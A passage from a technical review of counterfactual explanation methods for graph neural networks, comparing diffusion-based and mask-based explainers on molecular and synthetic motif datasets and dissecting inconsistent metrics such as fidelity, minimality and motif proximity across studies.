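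The first loss measures how closely the network reconstructs the original graph. It encourages typical graphs only indirectly, by making one network reconstruct the whole training set. Chen and colleagues report that D4Explainer changed more than 80% of predictions when it modified only 5% of the edges, and that its counterfactuals were statistically closer to the datasets than those of the other methods.

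Bechtoldt and Bender found much lower validity, with D4Explainer changing 13.8% of predictions on Mutagenicity and none on a dataset of tweets. This may be partly because D4Explainer checks for flips using fractional edge weights, whereas Bechtoldt and Bender applied a threshold to the weights first.

#### Diffusion inversion

Bechtoldt and Bender's own method, GDCE-I, can change atoms and bond types as well as edges. Its diffusion model learns to generate graphs of a requested class, using the explained model's predictions as labels. During generation, a guidance strength $s$ exaggerates the effect of the requested class:

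$$p=p_{\text{general}}+s\,\big(p_{\text{class}}-p_{\text{general}}\big).$$

If an atom has a 30% chance of being nitrogen in general and a 45% chance in the requested class, a strength of 3 raises the chance to 75%.

GDCE-I stays close to the original graph by recording the random numbers that would make the diffusion model reproduce it, then repeating the process with the same numbers but a different class. At each position it chooses the type $k$ with the highest $\log p_k+g_k$, where $g_k$ is the recorded number, so the type changes only if the new class shifts the probabilities enough. Suppose an atom has probabilities of 0.7 for carbon and 0.3 for nitrogen, with recorded numbers of 0.2 and −0.5. The sums are −0.16 and −1.70, so the atom is carbon. If the new class raises the probability of nitrogen to 0.6, the sums are −0.72 and −1.01, and the atom remains carbon. If it raises the probability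 to 0.75, the sums are −1.19 and −0.79, and the atom becomes nitrogen.

GDCE-I also limits how much of the graph it regenerates. It starts with a little noise, adds more until the explained model's prediction changes, and returns the first counterfactual it finds.

The table shows results for Mutagenicity, with the same GCN explained throughout. The first three columns give percentages of all test molecules. The last gives the number of added and deleted edges as a percentage of the original number of edges.

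| Method | Prediction changed | Second model's prediction changed too | Also a valid molecule | Edges edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 60 |
| C2Explainer | 68.8 | 55.8 | 0.2 | 139 |
| XPlore | 92.2 | 58.6 | 5.0 | 39 |
| D4Explainer | 13.8 | 13.2 | 12.0 | 40 |
| GDCE-I | 97.0 | 88.6 | 74.4 | 34 |

GDCE-I clearly leads on all four measures, but the margin depends on which model is being explained. CF² changed 82.0% of predictions and C2Explainer changed 98.4% with the classifiers from their own papers.

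GDCE-I's counterfactuals are still far from minimal. It edited 34% of the edges, or about ten bonds in an average molecule, and replaced 11% of the atoms. In GNNX-Bench, RCExplainer changed 60% of predictions on Mutagenicity with a single deletion, but most of the resulting molecules split into disconnected pieces.

A learned distribution doesn't guarantee that a graph follows the rules either. On Benzene, GDCE-I changed 88.8% of the GCN's predictions, but only 36.0% of its attempts also changed the second model's prediction and gave a valid molecule. Stronger guidance makes this worse. On Mutagenicity, raising $s$ from 1 to 5 increased the share of changed predictions from 74.0% to 99.8% but reduced the share of those changes that gave valid molecules from 85.2% to 77.6%.

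The recorded random numbers, which are the paper's main innovation, seem to matter less than the diffusion model. A version that drew new random numbers changed every prediction on Mutagenicity and preserved slightly more edges and atoms than the version with recorded numbers. Without requiring the second model to agree, 80.4% of its attempts produced counterfactuals that were valid molecules, compared with 81.6% for the recorded version.

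Bechtoldt and Bender also examined 116 molecules that contained a benzene ring with an NO₂ group and were classified as mutagenic by the model. GDCE-I changed 115 of the predictions, and 93.0% of the counterfactuals modified this pattern. In one case it replaced the NO₂ group with SO₂. This substitution is chemically more informative than a missing bond, although only 72.2% of the counterfactuals were valid molecules.

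Using diffusion requires a separate diffusion model for every dataset, which a mask doesn't need. Bechtoldt and Bender expect no benefit from it on synthetic graphs with planted patterns, and consider masks the better choice where training a generative model is too difficult. They also caution that many chemical properties depend on a molecule's three-dimensional shape, which its graph doesn't describe.

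### What a realistic counterfactual can hide

A realistic counterfactual can make a model look more sensible than it is. If the search adds an edge to a tree and the prediction changes to "cycle", a user may conclude that the model recognises cycles. The same model might also predict "cycle" for a graph with no edges, but a search restricted to realistic graphs would never find that graph. This matters to a developer who wants to know how the model behaves on corrupted data or under attack, though it may not matter to someone who will only give the model real graphs.

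Restricting counterfactuals to realistic graphs can also hide unwanted cues. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a training set contains both an NO₂ group and a chlorine atom, the harmless molecules contain neither, and the model relies only on the chlorine. A generative model trained on the same data will tend to remove both. A user who sees the NO₂ group disappear then wrongly concludes that the model has learned the relevant chemistry. An unrestricted mask would need to change only the chlorine. The resulting molecule, with NO₂ but no chlorine, might be unusual, but it would show that the model relies on chlorine.

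The test with a second model can discard the same evidence. If the second model relies on NO₂, removing the chlorine changes only the first model's prediction, and the test classifies the flip as adversarial. That is a sensible reason to reject the counterfactual as an explanation of toxicity in general, even though it accurately explains the first model's prediction.

Bechtoldt and Bender's results for Benzene contain a milder example. A molecule's true class there depends only on whether it has a benzene ring. When the explained model also received bond types, GDCE-I changed the prediction for 94.8% of the molecules. Among the counterfactuals that were valid molecules, 86.4% had gained or lost the ring as required. In the other 13.6%, the model changed its prediction even though the ring had not been gained or lost. All of these were attempts to create a ring, because every valid counterfactual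 meant to remove one did so.

An unrealistic edit can also point to a fault in the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a paper that a model wrongly assigns to theoretical mathematics because the paper lacks citations to AI conferences. Linking it to an "ICLR Best Paper Award" node corrects the prediction. The paper's author cannot add the award, but the edit shows a developer that the model may depend too heavily on a few prominent nodes.

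Undoing the edits of a realistic counterfactual one at a time can separate the cues the model uses from those that merely accompany them. In the chlorine example, restoring the NO₂ group does not change the new prediction, but restoring the chlorine brings back the old one. The partly restored molecules may be out of distribution, so identifying the cues the model uses may require testing it on unrealistic graphs.

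## What the measurements show

Researchers judge counterfactual methods by how often they change a prediction, how few edits they need and how well those edits match a known pattern. Definitions of these measures vary, though their names are fairly standard. Even the simplest measure, the share of changed predictions, differed by 40 percentage points between two tests of CF-GNNExplainer on the same kind of graph.

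### Validity, size, sparsity and minimality

Validity measures how often a method changes the prediction. Explanation size is averaged over the successful cases only, so a method can lower its average by failing on the hard ones. Suppose five of ten nodes need one deletion each and the rest need five each. A method that solves only the easy half averages 1, while a method that finds the smallest counterfactual for every node averages 3. Verma and colleagues raise this objection to CF-GNNExplainer, whose small explanation sizes they call "deceptive". Comparing sizes only on the nodes that both methods solve would be fairer.

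Sparsity measures the number of edits relative to the size of the graph. Lucic and colleagues report the share of the neighbourhood's edges that remain, so deleting 2 of 20 edges gives 0.9, and higher is better. De Sanctis and colleagues divide the number of edits by the size of the graph, so lower is better.

Minimality tests whether a counterfactual contains unnecessary edits. Villia and colleagues apply each subset of its edits to the original graph and compute the share of subsets that leave the prediction unchanged. On the four-node graph, deleting both $a$ and $b$ changes the prediction. Deleting $a$ alone also changes it, but deleting $b$ alone does not, so half of these smaller subsets leave the prediction unchanged. This test is stricter than Yao and Zhao's irreducibility check, which restores one edge at a time, because it also covers subsets that leave out several edits.

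### Conflicting uses of "fidelity"

Lucic and colleagues define fidelity as the share of nodes whose prediction stays the same after the deletions. This equals one minus validity, so lower values are better for a counterfactual method. Villia and colleagues define it as the drop in the probability of the original class, averaged over the cases where the method found a counterfactual, and higher values are better.

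Suppose two methods explain predictions for the same ten nodes. Method A changes nine predictions and lowers the probability of the original class by an average of 0.4 in those nine cases. Method B changes only four predictions but lowers that probability by an average of 0.8 in those four.

| Definition of fidelity | Better value | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that stay the same | low | 0.1 | 0.6 | A |
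| Average drop in probability, solved cases only | high | 0.4 | 0.8 | B |
| Average drop in probability, failures counted as 0 | high | 0.36 | 0.32 | A |

The same reversal occurs in real results. On Tree-Cycles, Villia and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.98 for CF-GNNExplainer, which changed 39% of the predictions, and 0.20 for D4Explainer, which changed all of them. Under the definition in the original CF-GNNExplainer paper, D4Explainer would score a perfect 0 and CF-GNNExplainer a poor 0.61.

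In work on factual explanations, the word refers to keeping the prediction. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, describes a version that holds the selected features fixed, varies all the others, and averages the model's score. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, measure the opposite, unfaithfulness:

$$1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')},$$

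where $p$ contains the class probabilities for the full input, $p'$ those for the explanation alone, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. A good counterfactual edit may consist of one edge that is far from sufficient to preserve the prediction, so it would do badly on both of these scores.

### Planted motifs

Validity and size don't measure whether a method found the edges that matter, so researchers test this on graphs with planted patterns, called motifs, such as the rings in Tree-Cycles, the houses in BA-Shapes and the three-by-three grids in Tree-Grid. Each node's label indicates whether it belongs to a motif and, in BA-Shapes, whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house. For a node in a motif, the motif counts as the correct explanation.

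Studies score the match in several ways. Suppose a method explains a ring node by deleting one edge of the ring and the edge that joins the ring to the tree:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct only if every edit lies inside the motif (Lucic and colleagues) | 0 |
| Share of edits inside the motif (Verma and colleagues) | 0.50 |
| Motif proximity: share of edits that touch the motif (Villia and colleagues) | 1 |
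| Jaccard similarity to the whole motif (Agarwal and colleagues) | 0.14 |

The last measure suits factual explanations. Even a perfect counterfactual that cuts a single edge of the ring would score only 1/6, or 0.17.

All four scores depend on the assumption that the trained model uses the motif. If it doesn't, a method that faithfully explains the model gets a low score. Faber and colleagues (2021) dispute this assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. Agarwal and colleagues restate the pitfalls: several patterns may each be enough to predict the correct class, a weak model may have learned something else, and a trivial guess such as a random edge may match the supposed answer.

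In BA-2Motifs, the task is to tell graphs with a five-node ring from graphs with a house. *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, 2024) points out that a model can do this from the average degree alone, without recognising either shape. Both kinds of graph have 25 nodes, but a house has one more edge than a ring, so the average degree is exactly 2.00 in graphs with a ring and 2.08 in graphs with a house.

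Fontanesi and colleagues trained three types of network, each of which classified every graph correctly. They then scored the importance of each node with integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, and measured how well the scores ranked the motif's nodes above the rest. The AUC was 1, a perfect ranking, for a graph isomorphism network, but 0.78 for a graph echo state network, whose message-passing weights stay untrained. When they instead took the nodes with more than three links as the correct answer, the echo state network scored 1 and the isomorphism network 0.41. The two models had evidently learned different rules. For a model that used only the average degree, deleting any edge from a house graph, however far from the house, would be a correct counterfactual.

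Even a model that uses the motif may need only part of it. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports that for several node types in BA-Shapes, the square or the triangle inside the house was enough for the correct prediction. It proposes testing candidate motifs on the trained GNN and treating the most compact one that is enough for the correct prediction as the correct explanation for that model.

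Some evidence supports motif tests. Tan and colleagues found that on three datasets, their necessity and sufficiency scores, which need no planted motif, ranked methods much as motif accuracy did. But a good match with the motif is easier to interpret than a poor one, because a method is unlikely to pick out a small motif in a large graph repeatedly by chance, while a poor match may be due to either the method or the model.

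### CF-GNNExplainer's original test

Lucic and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN on each of the three node datasets and compared CF-GNNExplainer with four baselines. Each GCN reached at least 87% accuracy. The first baseline used random masks. The second kept only the edges in the target node's immediate neighbourhood, and the third deleted those edges. The fourth deleted the subgraph that GNNExplainer marked as important, which was set to the same size as the motif.

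Each cell gives the percentage of predictions changed, the average number of deleted edges, and the accuracy in percent. Accuracy covers only nodes that the model placed in a motif.

| Method | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid | BA-Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 79 / 2.1 / 94 | 93 / 1.5 / 96 | 61 / 2.4 / 96 |
| Random masks | 100 / 4.7 / 63 | 100 / 9.1 / 77 | 100 / 503 / 17 |
| Keep only the edges around the target | 68 / 15.6 / 45 | 68 / 29.3 / 72 | 40 / 504 / 18 |
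| Delete the edges around the target | 54 / 2.1 / – | 39 / 2.3 / – | 79 / 10.6 / 99 |
| GNNExplainer | 45 / 6 / 46 | 65 / 11.8 / 74 | 18 / 6 / 24 |

CF-GNNExplainer was the only method tested that made small and accurate edits on all three datasets. The comparison with GNNExplainer is not very informative, as Lucic and colleagues acknowledge, because GNNExplainer was not designed to change predictions.

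Random masks changed every prediction, but they deleted far more edges than the learned masks did. Lucic and colleagues drew the starting numbers between −1 and 1 and set the threshold at 0, so each edge had an even chance of deletion and a typical mask removed half the neighbourhood. The baseline repeats the draw and keeps the smallest counterfactual. Repetition reduces the deletions to 4.7 of the 19 edges in an average Tree-Cycles neighbourhood, but it hardly helps on BA-Shapes, where 503 of 1,106 edges are still deleted. A random search that started with single deletions would have been a stronger baseline.

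The random masks, which can only delete edges, found a counterfactual for every node. Deleting edges could therefore have produced a counterfactual for the 21%, 7% and 39% of nodes where CF-GNNExplainer found none, so its search failed on those nodes.

Deleting the edges around the target, which isolates it, changed 54% of the predictions on Tree-Cycles and 39% on Tree-Grid. None of the nodes whose predictions changed had been in the motif class. Since 59% of the nodes in Tree-Cycles and 42% in Tree-Grid lie outside the motifs, the model apparently assigned almost any isolated node to the motif class. An isolated node is not part of a ring, so some deletions counted as successful on these datasets may depend on the model's arbitrary response to a node without neighbours.

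### Six methods for whole graphs

In September 2026, Villia and colleagues published a broader comparison that includes methods able to add edges. For graph classification, they tested CF², D4Explainer, RSGG-CE, GCFExplainer, GIST and an exhaustive search. GIST uses style transfer, a technique from image processing, to move a graph across the model's decision boundary. They used GCFExplainer only as a reference because it looks for counterfactuals that many graphs share.

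The synthetic datasets extend BA-2Motifs with cliques and, in one case, with a third class of graphs whose motif lacks an edge. The real ones are BBBP (molecules) and two sets of sentences, Twitter and Graph-SST5. Each cell gives the validity in percent and the average size of the best counterfactual:

| Dataset | Exhaustive search | GCFExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer | RSGG-CE | GIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
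| BA-2Motifs | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 4.3 | 79 / 5.1 | 88 / 36.7 | 96 / 8.5 | 57 / 29.6 |
| BA-2Motifs, 3 classes | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 1.4 | 49 / 1.8 | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 8.4 | 73 / 29.9 |
| BA-3Motifs | 100 / 1.3 | 100 / 1.0 | 68 / 12.9 | 100 / 8.4 | 76 / 8.4 | 70 / 31.4 |
| BA-4Motifs | 100 / 1.2 | 100 / 1.0 | 61 / 6.8 | 100 / 5.8 | 100 / 4.3 | 79 / 31.1 |
| BBBP | 65 / 1.6 | 100 / 16.8 | 22 / 2.1 | 90 / 10.5 | 34 / 4.7 | 38 / 28.0 |
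| Twitter | 44 / 1.4 | 100 / 18.3 | 1 / 1.6 | 82 / 8.2 | 38 / 7.9 | 79 / 32.4 |
| Graph-SST5 | 54 / 1.4 | 100 / 17.2 | 6 / 2.2 | 86 / 9.0 | 45 / 8.7 | 80 / 25.7 |

On the real datasets, every method with a validity above 65% needed eight or more edits. These graphs have only about 19 to 25 edges on average, so GIST's 26 to 32 edits effectively produce a different graph. Larger edits also lower the original class's probability further. On BBBP, the drop was 0.85 for D4Explainer and 0.39 for the exhaustive search. Methods that make the largest edits therefore tend to score best on this measure. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* also warns that the drop in probability cannot show whether the edited graph is outside the training distribution.

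Motif proximity was low for most methods:

| Method | BA-2Motifs | BA-2Motifs, 3 classes | BA-3Motifs | BA-4Motifs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Exhaustive search | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GCFExplainer | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| D4Explainer | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| GIST | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In a graph of 25 nodes with a ring or a house attached by one edge, a random deletion touches the motif about a quarter of the time, and a random addition about 38% of the time. RSGG-CE and GIST therefore scored no better than chance at finding the motif, and D4Explainer scored barely better. CF² did best overall.

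Villia and colleagues read low proximity as a failure to find the critical region, since changing the prediction should require changing the motif. But on the three-class dataset, Fontanesi and colleagues found that the exhaustive search changed every prediction with one edit, and only 24% of those edits touched the motif. That is about what one would expect if an edit almost anywhere were enough, as it could be in a model that relies on the number of edges.

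Running times differed even more than sizes. On Graph-SST5, D4Explainer trained for about 31 hours, GIST for nearly 7 hours and RSGG-CE for 14 seconds. After training, RSGG-CE took 0.1 seconds per graph and D4Explainer took 7 seconds. For CF² and GCFExplainer, the published "training time" is the time per graph multiplied by the number of graphs, so adding the two figures would count the same work twice.

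### CF² against exhaustive search

The exhaustive search tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until one changes the prediction. On the synthetic graphs, it beat CF² on both validity and size. On BA-3Motifs, CF² changed 68% of the predictions by deleting almost half of each graph's edges, while the search changed all of them with an average of 1.3 edits. On BA-2Motifs, the search was also faster, taking 0.2 seconds per graph while CF² took 0.5.

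The real datasets are harder for the search. An average molecule in BBBP has 24 atoms and 25 bonds, which leaves 251 unlinked pairs of atoms. There are 326 ways to delete up to two bonds and 31,627 ways to add up to two, or about 10.3 million combinations. Testing them all would take almost three hours at one millisecond per run of the model. The search took an average of 43 seconds per molecule, against 1.6 seconds for CF². Some runs timed out, so its 65% validity is a lower bound on the share of molecules with a counterfactual of this size.

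CF² cannot add edges, so the difference in validity doesn't measure how well it trains its mask. A search limited to at most two edge deletions would separate the effect of this restriction from the effect of mask training, and its 326 combinations would take a third of a second to test.

The exhaustive search may not return the smallest counterfactual either. On BA-3Motifs and BA-4Motifs, it averaged 1.27 and 1.24 edits, while GCFExplainer changed every prediction with an average of 1.0. If both methods explained the same model and counted the same kinds of edit, a search that tests all single edits before any pair could not average more edits than GCFExplainer. The exhaustive search could do so if it tries two deletions before one addition.

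### Three methods for single nodes

For node classification, Villia and colleagues compared CF-GNNExplainer, CF² and D4Explainer. Each cell gives the validity in percent, the average number of edits and the motif proximity:

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100 / 1.1 / 0.64 | 69 / 22.9 / 0.52 | 53 / 34.9 / 0.64 |
| Tree-Cycles | 39 / 1.0 / 0.59 | 35 / 4.7 / 0.98 | 100 / 1.3 / 0.72 |
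| Cora | 100 / 2.7 / – | 4 / 1.2 / – | – |
| PubMed | 100 / 2.3 / – | 88 / 6.6 / – | – |

CF-GNNExplainer, the oldest of the three, did best on three of the four datasets and took 1 to 2.5 seconds per node. D4Explainer took 8 to 13 seconds on the synthetic graphs, after 30 to 75 minutes of training, and has no results for the citation networks. Villia and colleagues used the same settings for CF² on PubMed and Cora, but it changed 88% of the predictions on PubMed and only 4% on Cora, so one set of weights in the loss evidently does not suit every graph.

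The motif scores on Tree-Cycles are puzzling. In the newer test, each of CF-GNNExplainer's explanations consists of one deleted edge, and the score covers only target nodes that belong to a ring. A proximity of 0.59 therefore means that 41% of the deleted edges were outside the ring, whereas 94% of the explanations in the original test lay entirely inside it. The model in the newer test may rely partly on edges outside the ring, the situation Faber and colleagues warned about.

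### Which subsets count towards minimality

An explanation that changes only one edge has no unnecessary edits, so its minimality score should be a perfect 1. In Villia and colleagues' results for whole graphs, the exhaustive search on BA-2Motifs makes one edit per graph and does score 1. In their results for single nodes, CF-GNNExplainer makes one deletion per node on Tree-Cycles but scores 0.5.

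The likely reason is that the calculations include different subsets. A set with one edit has two subsets, the empty set and the full set. The empty set leaves the prediction unchanged and the full set changes it, so counting both gives 1/2. Leaving out the full set leaves only the empty set, which gives 1/1.

Including the full set also favours larger explanations. If all $k$ edits are needed and no smaller subset changes the prediction, the score is

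$$\frac{2^k-1}{2^k},$$

which is 0.5 for one edit, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. A single decisive edge would then rank below three edges that work only together. Leaving out the full set gives every such explanation a score of 1.

Neither way of counting explains all the figures. If the calculation includes the empty set, a counterfactual with $k$ edits scores at least $1/2^k$. CF-GNNExplainer's explanations on Cora average 2.73 edits, so their average score cannot fall below about 0.15, but the published value is 0.066. The published value may include larger counterfactuals found during the search, since Villia and colleagues average minimality over all counterfactuals for a case. Their minimality scores for nodes and for whole graphs should not be compared.

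The exhaustive search gets perfect scores because of how it is designed. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* says the search tries the smallest sets of edits first and stops at the first success, so the smaller subsets have already failed.

### Why CF-GNNExplainer's results differ

Verma and colleagues also tested CF-GNNExplainer, using its authors' code, so there are three sets of results. Each cell gives the percentage of predictions changed and the average number of deletions:

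| Dataset | Original test, 2022 | Verma and colleagues, 2023 | Villia and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 79 / 2.1 | 51 / 1.05 | 39 / 1.0 |
| Tree-Grid | 93 / 1.5 | 90 / 1.4 | – |
| BA-Shapes | 61 / 2.4 | 63 / 1.3 | 100 / 1.1 |

The gaps are too large to be explained by which test nodes happened to be chosen. Villia and colleagues used 88 test nodes on Tree-Cycles, so the 95% confidence interval around the 39% runs from about 29% to 49%, far below 79%.

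The two studies used slightly different graphs. Lucic and colleagues list 1,950 edges for Tree-Cycles and 4,100 for BA-Shapes, counting each edge in both directions. Villia and colleagues list 971 and 2,055, or 1,942 and 4,110 when counted the same way. Each study evidently generated its own copies with different random edges, but differences this small are unlikely to matter much by themselves.

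The test nodes may also have been of different types. Verma and colleagues report that 76.38% of predictions stayed the same for CF² on Tree-Cycles, which matches 55 out of 72. A test set with a fifth of the graph's nodes would contain about 72 ring nodes, so they may have explained predictions only for ring nodes.

Both the original test and the 2026 test used 500 rounds and $\beta=0.5$, but Villia and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, while Lucic and colleagues report 0.1. Without momentum, a mask number can fall from 1 to 0 within 500 rounds at the lower rate only if its slope averages at least 0.2, compared with 0.02 at the higher rate. This could explain the lower validity on Tree-Cycles, but by itself it would also lower validity on BA-Shapes, where validity rose. Momentum might have offset the lower rate there, but Villia and colleagues do not say whether they used it.

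A difference between the models being explained is a more promising explanation. The original models apparently assigned isolated nodes to the motif class, so the search could change a tree node's prediction by cutting it off from its neighbours. If the 2026 model instead assigns isolated nodes to the tree class, deleting edges would work only for the roughly 41% of nodes that lie on rings, usually with one cut. This fits the published validity of 39% and average size of 1.0.

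For BA-Shapes, the best clue is the size of the explanations. In 2026 a single deletion was enough for nearly every node, including those in the dense random network, while random masks in the original test needed hundreds. A model would behave this way if its predictions lay close to the boundary between classes, perhaps because it had less training. This remains a guess, because Villia and colleagues list the settings of each explainer but not the architecture or accuracy of the explained models.

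Even the methods within the 2026 study may not have explained the same model. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer lowered the original class's probability by an average of 0.984 for the 39% of nodes it solved, so the model must have given those classes probabilities close to 1. With two classes, D4Explainer had to lower that probability by more than 0.48 on average to change the same predictions. Its average drop over all nodes was only 0.198, which leaves an average drop of less than 0.02 for the other 61%. If both methods explained the same model, its probabilities for the original class would have to be close to 1 for the first group of nodes and close to 0.5 for the rest.

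The results of Verma and colleagues suggest that the search is also at fault. A version of their method InduCE that could only delete edges changed every prediction on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid and 93% on BA-Shapes, deleting 1.2 to 1.4 edges on average. In the same study, CF-GNNExplainer left 49%, 10% and 37% of the predictions unchanged, respectively, so most of those nodes probably had a small counterfactual that it did not find.
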